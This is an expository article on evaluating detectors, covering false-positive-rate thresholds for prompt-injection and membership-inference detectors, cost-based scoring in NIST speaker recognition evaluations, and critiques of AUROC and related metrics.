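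The spacing of the thresholds may explain this result. Shire and Kim used steps of 0.002 when they chose thresholds on validation data. If they did the same in the first search, they skipped everything between 0.998 and 1. Useful thresholds can lie in that gap. Jacob and colleagues, for example, had to set PromptGuard's threshold to 0.99988 to bring its FPR down to about 1%. In the second search, DistilBERT met both the 10% target and a stricter 5% target, but caught only 78.9% of attacks. The frontier is therefore better evidence that avoiding false alarms on the hard prompts means missing many attacks than that it is impossible.

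Shire and Kim also report a partial AUC of 0.850 for DeBERTa at FPRs up to 10%, against 0.937 for DistilBERT, and conclude that DistilBERT ranks cases better in this range. But TPR never falls as FPR rises along an ROC curve, so if DeBERTa's TPR is 98.4% at 1% FPR, its average TPR up to 10% FPR must be at least 0.9 × 0.984, or 0.886. The 0.850 and the 98.4% can't both be right unless they come from different data.

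### One name for two measurements

"TPR at 1% FPR" can mean the TPR read from the test ROC curve at an oracle threshold, or the TPR at a threshold fixed beforehand on calibration data. In the second case, the realised FPR might be 0.6% or 3% instead of 1%, so readers need it to interpret the TPR.

Carlini and colleagues used the oracle version, choosing each attack's threshold from its ROC curve. Jacob and colleagues did the same, and write that in retrospect they should have chosen thresholds on their validation data. Akinrele and Gowda committed to a threshold for their F1 results but read TPR at 1% FPR off the test curve. They could hardly have set a 1% threshold on their validation set, which had only 41 harmless prompts. Shire and Kim committed to thresholds that maximized F1 on validation data, but their 98.4% at 1% FPR appears to come from the test curve. Tehabsim and colleagues used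 committed thresholds in their study of jailbreak detectors.

The difference matters a great deal for LiRA. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained 256 models and attacked each in turn. They set the oracle threshold using the attacked model's own scores. The committed threshold was the median of the thresholds from the other 255 models, which a real attacker could calculate without knowing which records the attacked model was trained on. The target FPR was 0.001% in both cases.

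With oracle thresholds, the realised FPR was zero and every alarm was correct. Zero was the only way to meet the 0.001% target, because CIFAR-10 supplies at most about 30,000 non-members per model, and 0.001% of them is less than one image. With committed thresholds, on CIFAR-10 models trained to avoid overfitting, the realised FPR averaged 0.033%, or 33 times the target, and varied widely from model to model. If one record in a hundred is a member, average precision drops from 100% with oracle thresholds to 67% with committed ones. Jebreel and Sánchez accept the oracle version as an upper bound for someone auditing a model's privacy, but it overstates what an outside attacker could achieve.

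Committed thresholds also miss their target at more ordinary FPRs. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), thresholds set for a 5% FPR gave actual FPRs between 2.4% and 8.6% over 20 random splits of the data into 200 and 800 cases. The average was 4.8%, so the procedure was sound, but an operator sets the threshold from only one split. The size of the calibration set largely determines this spread, and a change in the traffic adds to it.

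The oracle version is still useful for comparing scores. If one detector's committed threshold gives an FPR of 2.4% and another's gives 8.6%, the second may catch more targets only because it raises more alarms. Comparing their TPRs at the same FPR removes that difference. *Readout and Operating-Point Sensitivity in Event-Stream Candidate Selection* describes such a comparison as a "retrospective matched-FPR diagnostic" and not a deployable threshold. *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models* (2026) reports both versions, with the FPR each committed threshold achieved. *ArtifactBench* (2026), which covers detectors of AI-generated music, reports AUROC separately from results at a committed threshold so that readers don't mistake a lucky calibration for a better detector.

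Some points on a test curve don't correspond to any threshold. In *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026), 24 of 59,706 harmless cases share the highest score, so no threshold gives an FPR between zero and 0.04%. A version of the PromptShield detector caught 31% of injections at 0.1% FPR, but Jacob and colleagues recorded 0% at 0.05% FPR because no usable threshold had an FPR that low.

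### Who chose 1%?

The false-alarm rates in these prompt-injection and membership-inference studies come from researchers, not from an operator's budget. For prompt injection, Jacob and colleagues used four FPRs from 0.05% to 1%, and Akinrele and Gowda used 1%, 5% and 10%. Shire and Kim set a target of 10% for their hard prompts, but they call this target permissive and describe it as a reference point, not a requirement for deployment. For membership inference, Carlini and colleagues suggested 0.1% and 0.001%, and *LeakBoost* follows what it calls the convention in recent work.

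The choice of FPR can change which detector does better. InjecGuard beats PromptGuard at 1% and 0.5% FPR. At 0.1%, PromptGuard leads, catching 9.4% of injections against InjecGuard's 6.6%. At 0.05%, InjecGuard leads again, with 4.3% against 1.5%. A researcher who picks the FPR after seeing the results can favour either detector, much as with an oracle threshold. Carlini and colleagues recommend always publishing the full curve on logarithmic axes as well, which makes such a choice visible.

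A better defence of a stated FPR is that operators can often choose the rate themselves, because they know how many alarms they can handle. Suppose a team can check 200 alarms a day and its service receives 100,000 requests a day. If attacks are rare, nearly all of those requests are harmless, so the FPR has to stay at or below about 0.2%. At the customary 1%, the team would face about 1,000 false alarms a day. The team doesn't need to know exactly how rare attacks are or how much harm a missed one would do. It also doesn't need examples of attacks to set the threshold. *CyberCane*, for instance, sets its phishing detection thresholds using only legitimate mail.

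A stated false-alarm rate also gives developers a target to maintain when they replace a detector. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* treats the target FPR as a requirement that the new model should also meet, as long as harmless traffic still resembles the calibration data.

Review capacity is less useful for setting a limit on false alarms when a detector blocks requests automatically, because nobody has to review the alarms. The limit then depends on how many harmless users the operator is willing to turn away to stop one attack. Advocates of cost-based evaluation object that a fixed FPR builds in such a trade-off without stating it.

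## The case for scoring decisions by their cost

An operator who can assign a cost to each kind of error can derive the threshold from those costs and the base rate, without having to pick a false-alarm rate. The evaluation then scores the detector by the expected cost of its decisions at that threshold. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) recommends this measure for every classifier whose users receive a decision. It rejects AUROC for that purpose, along with any error rate measured at a threshold taken from the test data, because such measures leave out the step of setting the threshold.

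### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the detector stays silent about a case, the expected cost is the cost of a miss times the probability that the case is a target. If it raises an alarm, the expected cost is the cost of a false alarm times the probability that the case is harmless. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

P(target | score) × miss cost ≥ P(harmless | score) × false-alarm cost

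Bayes' rule splits the odds that a case is a target into two factors:

P(target | score) / P(harmless | score) = likelihood ratio × base rate / (1 − base rate)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the score is among target cases than among harmless ones. Putting the second line into the first gives the Bayes threshold. The detector should raise an alarm when

likelihood ratio ≥ (false-alarm cost × (1 − base rate)) / (miss cost × base rate)

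In *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, a guide to their software for evaluating speaker recognition, Brümmer and de Villiers (2011) point out that the two costs and the base rate affect decisions only through the threshold. With equal costs and a base rate of 1%, the threshold is 99. With a base rate of 0.1% and misses ten times as costly as false alarms, it is 99.9, so the decisions are almost the same.

For the invented detector, whose two bell curves are 2.33 apart, dividing the height of one curve by the height of the other gives a likelihood ratio of exp(2.33 × score − 2.71). It reaches 99 at a score of 3.14. Here is what the detector does with 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are targets, when both errors cost the same:

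| Threshold | FPR | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 250 | 4,950 | 5,200 | 5.20 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 500 | 990 | 1,490 | 1.49 |
| 3.14 | 0.08% | 791 | 84 | 875 | 0.875 |
| No alarms | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

The normalised cost is the miss rate plus 99 times the FPR, so never raising an alarm has a cost of exactly 1. At the customary 1% FPR, the detector produces about 50% more errors than switching it off would. Although its AUROC is 0.95, even the best threshold produces only an eighth fewer errors than switching it off. The detector is more useful when misses are more serious. If a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the best threshold falls to 2.15, where the detector catches 57% of targets and the normalised cost is 0.58.

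### How NIST scores speaker recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996, and they are the most developed example of cost-based scoring. In the 2024 round, known as SRE24, the recordings were telephone calls and videos in Tunisian Arabic, French and English. Each trial paired a sample of a known person's voice with a test recording, and the system had to judge whether that person was speaking in it. A target is therefore a true match, and a false alarm is a stranger whom the system accepts. The rules that NIST (2024) published beforehand work as follows:

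1. For each trial, the team submits the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The system may not use the other test trials to calculate it.
2. NIST assumes equal costs and two base rates, 1% and 0.5%. The Bayes thresholds are therefore 99 and 199, and NIST accepts a match when the submitted number exceeds log 99 (4.60) or log 199 (5.29).
3. At the lower threshold, the cost is the miss rate plus 99 times the FPR. At the higher one, it is the miss rate plus 199 times the FPR. NIST averages the two.
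4. For audio, NIST repeats the calculation in eight groups, which it forms by the speaker's sex and by whether the two recordings share a language and a type of source. The average over the groups is the actual cost, the primary measure.
5. NIST then uses the labels to find the thresholds that would have given the lowest cost. The result is the minimum cost.

The teams never choose a threshold. They have to submit numbers that accurately measure what they are supposed to measure, a property called calibration. The gap between actual and minimum cost is the cost added by poor calibration. Brümmer and de Villiers call a system badly calibrated when its actual cost exceeds 1 on the normalised scale, the cost of a system that ignores the recordings.

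Up to 2010, teams had to submit accept-or-reject decisions along with their scores. Brümmer and de Villiers explain that asking for likelihood ratios changes little if the evaluator applies only one known threshold, because a team can find the best cut-off on its own scale and add a constant to every score so that the cut-off matches NIST's threshold. With two thresholds, the spread of the scores matters as well as their position, and each further threshold would make it harder to do well with scores that aren't true likelihood ratios.

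### Actual and minimum costs in 2024

Eleven teams took part in SRE24, according to *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025). NIST doesn't name the teams in its summaries, but some teams have published their own results. *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24* (Cumani, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry from a group of mostly European institutions. *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24* (Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues) describes the entry from Johns Hopkins University and MIT, and *CL-UZH Submission to the NIST SRE 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Farhadipour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the University of Zurich's entry. Teams could train only on data that NIST specified in the "fixed" condition, but could add their own in the "open" condition.

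| Team | Condition | Minimum cost | Actual cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Fixed, audio | 0.514 | 0.530 | 0.016 |
| JHU-MIT | Fixed, audio | 0.547 | 0.574 | 0.027 |
| Zurich | Fixed, audio | 0.913 | 0.958 | 0.045 |
| JHU-MIT | Open, audio | 0.318 | 0.366 | 0.048 |
| ABC | Open, audio | 0.380 | 0.387 | 0.007 |
| Zurich | Open, audio | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.052 |
| Zurich | Fixed, audio-visual | 0.491 | 0.699 | 0.208 |

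Most of the gaps between minimum and actual cost are small, as expected from teams that knew how NIST would score them, but they still matter when comparing close competitors. In the open condition, JHU-MIT led ABC by 0.062 on minimum cost but by only 0.021 on actual cost. Zurich's audio-visual entry, which relied on faces alone, had an actual cost 42% above its minimum.

In the ABC entry, calibration reversed the ranking of two methods for comparing the voice representations produced by a neural network. Cumani and colleagues found that PLDA (probabilistic linear discriminant analysis) had a minimum cost of 0.602, against 0.616 for a simpler method that uses the angle between two vectors. But PLDA's actual cost was higher, at 0.639 against 0.626. A different calibration lowered PLDA's actual cost to 0.605, close to its minimum. Evaluating by minimum cost alone would have missed both the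 calibration problem and the gain from fixing it.

Villalba and colleagues found that a poor choice of calibration data can greatly increase a system's actual cost. NIST had supplied recordings of only 20 speakers that resembled the test data, and the team used them both to adapt its system and to calibrate its scores. When it calibrated on scores from a system already adapted to the same 20 people, it ran into the overfitting that scikit-learn's guide warns about. Its best single system had a minimum cost of 0.379 on the test data but an actual cost of 1.04, so using NIST's thresholds would have been worse than rejecting everybody. When the team instead adapted the system on ten of the speakers and calibrated on its scores for the other ten, the minimum cost was 0.374 and the actual cost was 0.395.

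During the evaluation, the team did not know which calibration to trust. It submitted a mixture, which gave this system an actual cost of 0.457. It recognised the better option only afterwards, so the 0.395 is a result in hindsight, although the principle behind it was available beforehand.

The gap also understates poor calibration, because the minimum cost is computed with a single threshold for all groups of trials at each operating point. If scores run higher when both recordings come from the telephone than when one comes from a video, no single threshold suits both groups, and the resulting errors count toward the minimum cost instead of the gap. Calibrating the same JHU-MIT system separately by source and language lowered its minimum cost from 0.453 to 0.374, so some of its apparent inability to tell voices apart was a mismatch between the groups' score scales.

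### Good ranking and bad decisions

Other contests in the field don't score calibration at all. The TidyVoice 2026 challenge, which tests whether systems can recognise a speaker across languages, ranks entries by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate and the FPR are the same. Finding that threshold requires the test labels. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan* adds minimum cost as a secondary measure, with equal costs and a base rate of 1%, the same settings as for NIST's lower threshold. But the challenge doesn't measure actual cost. If every score rises by the same amount in unfamiliar languages, an entry's results don't get worse, although a bank that had set its threshold on familiar languages would start letting strangers in. The JHU-MIT system would also have almost the same minimum cost under its two calibrations, even though one of them was worse than useless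 at NIST's thresholds.

The equal error rate does have a meaning for users, which Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, set out to explain. If a verifier is perfectly calibrated and the user applies the Bayes threshold for equal costs, then

share of wrong decisions ≤ min(base rate, 1 − base rate, equal error rate)

They prove this with calculus, but there is a shorter proof. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the overall error rate is that same value, whatever the proportion of targets. Rejecting everyone gives an error rate equal to the proportion of targets, and accepting everyone gives one equal to the proportion of non-targets. The Bayes threshold gives the lowest error rate of any threshold, so its error rate can't exceed any of these three.

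The invented detector has an equal error rate of about 12%. This is a useful limit on its errors when half of all cases are targets, but it is irrelevant when only 1% are, because rejecting every case would then keep the error rate to 1%. Ranking contest entries by equal error rate is therefore a poor guide to how they perform at the base rates most detectors face.

The bound also fails without calibration, as Brümmer and colleagues showed with a PLDA verifier. They calibrated its scores by rescaling and shifting them, then tested it on three datasets. On two of them, its error rate stayed close to the bound or somewhat above it. The third was very clean speech, with an equal error rate of only about 0.1%. The calibration failed there, and at some base rates the verifier made far more errors than a user would have made by ignoring it. These errors occurred because the scores had moved away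 from the thresholds, even though the verifier still ranked the trials almost perfectly.

A second verifier, trained on more varied recordings, was much better calibrated on all three datasets. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer, 2021) describes how it adjusts its calibration to the length and recording conditions of each sample. The paper also reports that, on kinds of recording absent from the training data, the minimum loss barely changed from one small batch of updates to the next, while the actual loss jumped up and down. A developer who watched only the minimum loss would have had no reason to prefer one version over another. The developers picked the version with the lowest actual loss on a collection of datasets that included two unfamiliar ones.

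### What a fixed false-alarm rate leaves unsaid

Brümmer and colleagues consider instead setting the threshold so that, say, 1% of harmless calibration scores lie above it. They agree that this is easier, but deny that it is safer or better. One reason they give is that the realised FPR may miss its target, but they admit that every calibration method has this problem, so it is not a reason to prefer another one.

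They also object that an independent test can't properly assess such a threshold, because both error rates may change. This goes too far in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues, for example, measured both rates on new prompts. But the two rates can't settle which of two detectors is better without some statement about costs. Suppose the base rate is 1%, and one detector catches 60% of targets with a realised FPR of 1.3%, while another catches 55% with 0.9%. If misses and false alarms cost the same, the second detector has the lower cost, 1.34 against 1.69. If a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm, the first has the lower cost, 0.46 against 0.49.

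Their main objection is that leaving out the costs and the base rate does not make them irrelevant. A badly chosen false-alarm rate does the same damage as a badly estimated cost. At the threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate, the invented detector has a likelihood ratio of about 15. If the base rate is also 1%, that threshold minimises cost only if a miss costs as much as 6.6 false alarms. The figure rises to 66 at a base rate of 0.1% and to about 660 at 0.01%. A team that uses the same 1% false-alarm rate for different services may be giving a missed attack a hundred times more weight in one than in another without having discussed it.

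A calibrated verifier is also more flexible. A bank and a forensic laboratory can use the same likelihood ratios, and each can calculate its own threshold from its costs and base rate, then recalculate it when either changes. A threshold set for a fixed false-alarm rate has to be set again from data.

### When costs are disputed or attackers choose the base rate

The classic defence of a fixed false-alarm rate comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who asked in 1933 which test detects the most while keeping its false-alarm rate below a given limit. Their answer was again a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Both approaches therefore use the same ideal score, and on a fixed population either one could produce any threshold the other does. But the operator needs to know the costs and the base rate to set the Bayes threshold, and only a limit on false alarms to set the Neyman-Pearson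 threshold.

Ferrer and colleagues concede in their guide to good practice that developers often can't determine costs in advance, since a missed match may matter far more in a search for a suspect than in access to a bank account. They recommend that in such cases the system output probabilities, and that evaluators judge these with a measure such as the Brier score, which penalises poor calibration as well as poor ranking. This leaves the operator to determine the costs, and the operator may be no better able to do so. A company and the customers it wrongly blocks will not agree on how much a false alarm matters, but both can check whether the company has kept to a false-alarm limit of one in a thousand.

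NIST has changed its assumptions several times. Brümmer and de Villiers express each set of costs as an effective base rate, the base rate that would give the same threshold if both errors cost the same. This rate was about 9% from 1997 to 2008 and 0.1% in 2010. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* used 1% and 5%, and the 2024 evaluation used 1% and 0.5%.

Averaging over two operating points, as *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022) also describes, makes the result depend less on either one. But contest organisers chose these numbers, just as researchers chose the customary 1% FPR. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about its own results and plots the minimum cost over a wide range of operating points. The BOSARIS software draws such plots for actual cost too, so readers who reject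 the organisers' assumptions can look up the cost under their own.

The move to 0.1% in 2010 also made false alarms so rare at the new threshold that the evaluation had too few trials to measure them well. Brümmer and de Villiers advise having at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms at the operating point of interest. At its best threshold for a 1% base rate, the invented detector would produce 30 false alarms in about 35,000 harmless cases.

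A wrong base rate can be as harmful as wrong calibration. Suppose the operator of the invented detector believes that 1% of cases are targets and sets the threshold at 3.14, but the true share is 0.1%. Among 100,000 cases, the detector misses 79 of the 100 targets and raises 84 false alarms. That makes 163 errors, compared with 100 if the detector were switched off. Brümmer and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the user and leave them out of the evaluation, because a verifier can't infer the base rate from the voices it processes. That is fair for comparing verifiers, but an operator is harmed by errors from a wrong base rate as well as those from wrong calibration.

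In security, attackers partly control the base rate. If they raise the share of attacks from 1% to 10%, the best threshold for the invented detector falls from 3.14 to 2.11, and an operator who doesn't notice will catch 21% of attacks instead of 59%. If the operator does keep updating the estimate, attackers can stay quiet until the threshold has risen and then strike. Neither tactic affects a limit on the FPR, because the FPR depends only on harmless traffic. Likelihood ratios are also weak here because nobody can calculate a trustworthy one for a kind of attack that has not yet appeared.

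A fixed false-positive rate can still lead to a high normalised cost. With equal costs and a base rate of 0.1%, the invented detector's normalised cost is about 10.5 at 1% FPR, compared with 1.6 from overestimating the base rate tenfold. The case for a fixed rate is that the operator can state it, keep it stable and check it without knowing what the attackers are doing. This case is strongest where there are adversaries, and weak in a field such as medical screening, where the base rate changes slowly and doctors can count the cases.

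### Matching the measure to what is known

Medical researchers have their own version of cost-based scoring, which starts from the threshold probability, the risk at which a doctor would just decide to act. A doctor who orders a biopsy when the chance of cancer is 10% or more in effect values finding one cancer as highly as avoiding nine needless biopsies. The net benefit of a test is

net benefit = true positives / all patients − (false positives / all patients) × p / (1 − p)

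where p is the threshold probability. This is the same measure as the normalised cost in a different form, since net benefit equals the base rate times (1 − normalised cost). As a cancer test with a base rate of 1%, the invented detector at 1% FPR would have a net benefit of 0.0039 for this doctor, equivalent to finding 39 cancers per 10,000 patients with no needless biopsies. For a doctor who acts only at 50%, the net benefit would be −0.0049, worse than testing nobody.

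Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots a test's net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. Readers can find the threshold that matches their priorities and see whether the test is worth using there.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to sort the common measures by whether the operator decides each case on its own merits or has a fixed number of alarms to raise, and by how precisely the threshold is known when the model is chosen.

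| | Each case on its own | Fixed number of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number known | Net benefit | Precision or recall among the top-scoring cases |
| Threshold or number uncertain | Brier score or log loss | AUROC or area under the precision-recall curve |

This settles part of the dispute over false-alarm rates. The team that can check 200 alarms a day belongs in the right-hand column, where the order of the scores is what counts. A filter that blocks requests automatically belongs in the left-hand column, where a measure that ignores calibration can mislead.

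Most researchers don't choose their measures this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two conferences not about health, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy, which amounts to net benefit with equal costs for both errors. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score or a similar measure. Flores and colleagues believe that most real deployments involve separate decisions and an uncertain threshold, which is the situation those measures suit.

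The Brier score is proportional to the average cost over every possible cost ratio, including ratios that no doctor would accept, a weakness that critics in medicine had already pointed out. (AUROC is also an average over costs, with weights that depend on the detector's scores.) Flores and colleagues therefore restrict the average to a plausible range. They raise predicted probabilities below the range to its lower end and reduce those above it to its upper end, calculate the Brier score, and subtract the score that a perfect forecast would get under the same restriction.

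They tried this on models that predict breast cancer, for which doctors may prescribe the preventive drug tamoxifen. Medical authorities have put the threshold for treatment at values from 1.66% to 3%. One model, which Flores and colleagues had tuned to a threshold of 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the other three. But it had the lowest cost over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, about 18% below the others. Its AUROC of 0.591 was in the middle of the group, which ranged from 0.574 to 0.606, so choosing by AUROC would not have identified it as the best model either.

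A range of this kind suits a prompt-injection filter whose owners can agree only that missing an attack is as bad as wrongly blocking between 20 and 200 users. It does not account for attackers changing how often they attack, because Flores and colleagues assume that the base rate stays the same between training and deployment. An evaluator who doubts that assumption has to repeat the calculation at several base rates and check whether the same detector still scores best.

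## What the area under the curve assumes, and how it can be gamed

Researchers can calculate AUROC without choosing a threshold, a misclassification cost or a base rate, so any two with the same scores and labels will get the same number. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, counts this objectivity among AUROC's merits, but argues that the calculation still contains an implicit assumption about misclassification costs, which differs for each detector.

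### Hand's objection

Let c be the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. Equal costs give c = 0.5, and c = 0.01 means a miss costs as much as 99 false alarms. If scores are probabilities, the Bayes threshold, which minimizes expected cost, is c itself. An evaluator who doesn't know c can work out the lowest achievable cost for each value of c and average the results, giving more weight to the likelier values.

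Hand showed that AUROC is an average of this kind. If the evaluator weights each threshold by how common that score is among all cases, then

average minimum cost = 4 × π × (1 − π) × (1 − AUROC)

where π is the base rate and the two costs add up to 2. The trouble is that the scores come from the detector under test. Each threshold is best for one value of c, so weighting the thresholds by a detector's scores also fixes the weight on every value of c, and another detector will fix different weights.

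The weights can differ a lot between detectors. Suppose 1% of cases are targets, and compare the invented detector with a weaker one whose bell curves are 1 apart instead of 2.33. The range in which a miss is as bad as 50 to 200 false alarms gets 12% of the weight in the invented detector's AUROC and 46% in the weaker detector's. But a missed attack is equally bad whichever detector the operator has installed. Hand likens comparing detectors by AUROC to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. He also draws two ROC curves, both with an area of 0.75. For one, about 70% of the weight falls on the case where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, while for the other, none does.

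Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every detector, proportional to c × (1 − c), so equal costs get the most weight and extreme cost ratios get very little. On a small set of bank customers, one model had the higher AUROC (0.591 against 0.567) and the other had the higher H (0.038 against 0.035). Both models were close to useless and Hand gives no margins of error, so the example shows only that the two measures can rank models differently.

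Hand admits that his default weights are arbitrary, and they work poorly for rare targets. If the owners of a prompt-injection filter think a miss is as bad as wrongly blocking 20 to 200 users, less than 1% of H's default weight falls in that range. Hand advises researchers who have a view about how bad each kind of error is to use their own weights and also report the result with the default ones. He and Anagnostopoulos later revised the default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012).

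### The reply, and a rule nobody would use

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra but reject his premise that operators always find the best threshold. Some operators have never heard of ROC analysis, and a threshold that was best on validation data may not be best on new data. Flach and colleagues instead imagine an operator who picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs. If every value of c is equally likely, then

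average cost = 2 × π × (1 − π) × (1 − AUROC) + (π² + (1 − π)²) / 2

The weights on c are now the same for all detectors, and a higher AUROC always means a lower average cost. AUROC is therefore coherent if operators choose thresholds in this way.

This threshold rule is probably never used in practice, because it flags half of all cases on average, even if only 1% are targets. At that base rate, the average cost is 0.490 for a perfect detector and 0.500 for a useless one, while switching the detector off would cost 0.01. Flach and colleagues prefer a version that includes the base rate in the costs, which in effect treats the two classes as equal in size. A perfect detector then has an average cost of 0.25 and a useless one 0.5, but the perfect detector's errors still come entirely from bad thresholds.

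In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...?*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) concede that AUROC is coherent when the operator must flag a fixed proportion of cases, because whether to flag a case then properly depends on the scores of the other cases. But AUROC treats every proportion as equally likely, so flagging hardly anyone gets the same weight as flagging almost everyone. They conclude that AUROC is either incoherent or inappropriate. For the team that can check 200 of its 100,000 daily requests, they would recommend counting the hits and errors at that proportion.

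A partial area under the curve removes some of the irrelevant proportions. Hand and Anagnostopoulos say that whether it is coherent depends on how the evaluator chooses the range and how the operator chooses the threshold within it. Flores and colleagues find that work on partial areas has not produced a clear interpretation in terms of decisions.

The dispute has continued in medicine, where *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) states that TPR and FPR are "not relevant to treatment choice". Both rates are conditional on whether the patient has the disease, which the doctor doesn't know, so a doctor with a reliable estimate of the patient's risk can ignore them. But someone deciding whether to adopt a test at a fixed threshold needs both rates to calculate its expected cost.

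### A metric for each way of setting the threshold

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, generalized the reply to Hand. They kept every value of c equally likely and calculated the average loss under different rules for setting the threshold. They found that several familiar metrics each correspond to the average loss under one of these rules.

| How the operator sets the threshold | Average cost |
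|---|---|
| Same threshold whatever the costs | Error rate at that threshold |
| Random point on a score scale from 0 to 1 | Mean absolute error (average gap between score and outcome) |
| Threshold equal to c | Brier score |
| Flag a random share of cases | 1/2 + π(1 − π)(1 − 2 × AUROC) |
| Flag a share of cases equal to 1 − c | 1/3 + π(1 − π)(1 − 2 × AUROC) |
| Best threshold for each c | Refinement loss (what remains of the Brier score after ideal recalibration) |

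The Brier score's place in the table follows from a short proof. A harmless case with score s sets off an alarm whenever c is below s, and each such alarm adds a loss of 2c. Integrating 2c from 0 to s gives s². The detector misses a target with score s whenever c is above s, and each miss adds a loss of 2(1 − c). Integrating that from s to 1 gives (1 − s)². The Brier score is the average of these squares over all cases.

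Choosing at random what share of cases to flag amounts to using a random case's score as the threshold. If that case is a target, on average half of the targets and a share 1 − AUROC of the harmless cases score higher. If it is harmless, on average a share AUROC of the targets and half of the harmless cases score higher. Weighting the two possibilities by the base rate gives the formula in the table.

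Hernández-Orallo and colleagues apply three of these rules to two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Average cost, threshold fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Average cost, threshold equal to c | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Average cost, share flagged equal to 1 − c | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A ranks the cases better, but its scores are poor estimates of probability. An operator who reads the scores as probabilities should choose B, and one who uses only the ranking should choose A.

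This settles the mathematical part of the dispute. Once Hand and his critics agree on how operators choose thresholds, they agree on what AUROC averages, and every metric assumes some way of choosing them. AUROC suits operators who choose what share of cases to flag and might choose any share from none to all, but not a detector that stays at one threshold. The scheme doesn't settle which costs to consider. Every row of the first table weights all values of c equally, including those no operator would accept.

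### Equal areas, crossing curves

A small example shows what an operator can lose by choosing a detector by AUROC. Two detectors each score 10 attacks and 100 harmless messages. Detector X ranks six attacks above every harmless message and the other four below 50 harmless messages and above the other 50. Detector Y ranks all ten attacks below 20 harmless messages and above the other 80. There are 1,000 ways to pair an attack with a harmless message, and each detector ranks the attack higher in 800 of them, so both have an AUROC of 0.8.

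| | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 20% FPR | TPR at 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Detector Y | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curves cross at an FPR of 20%. If Y's attacks ranked above 85 harmless messages instead of 80, its AUROC would rise to 0.85 and Y would look like the better detector, but it would still catch no attacks at 1% FPR.

An operator could improve Y's result slightly by flagging some messages at random, a method Hand describes for repairing a dent in an ROC curve. Y's top 30 messages contain all ten attacks and 20 harmless messages. Flagging each of the 30 with a probability of one in twenty gives an average FPR of 1% and an average TPR of 5%, still far below X's 60%.

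Curves often cross in practice. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten public datasets in which only one dataset had a classifier that was best at every threshold. He suggests that this is because developers improve a classifier in small steps, so they mostly compare versions with similar curves, which are likely to cross somewhere.

### The area under the threshold curve

AUROC also ignores how much room there is between the two classes. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tried to measure this for detectors that flag images unlike those in a classifier's training data. With scores running from 0 to 1, they plot the FPR and the miss rate against the threshold and average the two areas:

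AUTC = (area under the FPR curve + area under the miss-rate curve) / 2

AUTC stands for area under the threshold curve, and lower is better. It is 0 when every familiar image scores 0 and every unfamiliar one scores 1, and 0.5 for a random detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated three detectors, each with an AUROC of 100%, and found AUTCs of 5%, 29% and 43%. The detector at 5% left a wide gap between the two classes' scores, so many thresholds would have worked. The one at 43% left hardly any gap, so a slightly misplaced threshold would have caused errors.

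The formula is simpler than it looks. A harmless case is a false alarm at every threshold below its score, so the area under the FPR curve is the mean harmless score. In the same way, the area under the miss-rate curve is 1 minus the mean target score. Therefore

AUTC = 1/2 − (mean target score − mean harmless score) / 2

AUTC is the mean absolute error from the scheme of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, with the classes weighted equally. It measures the average loss for an operator who picks a threshold at random from the scale. That operator is as unrealistic as the one in the reply to Hand, but unlike AUROC, AUTC depends on how far apart the scores are.

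Developers can widen the gap between the two classes' scores without improving the detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes AUTC. A developer who knew which score separates the classes could change every score above it to 1 and every score below it to 0. The 43% detector's AUTC would drop to 0, but a small shift in its original scores would still cause the same errors.

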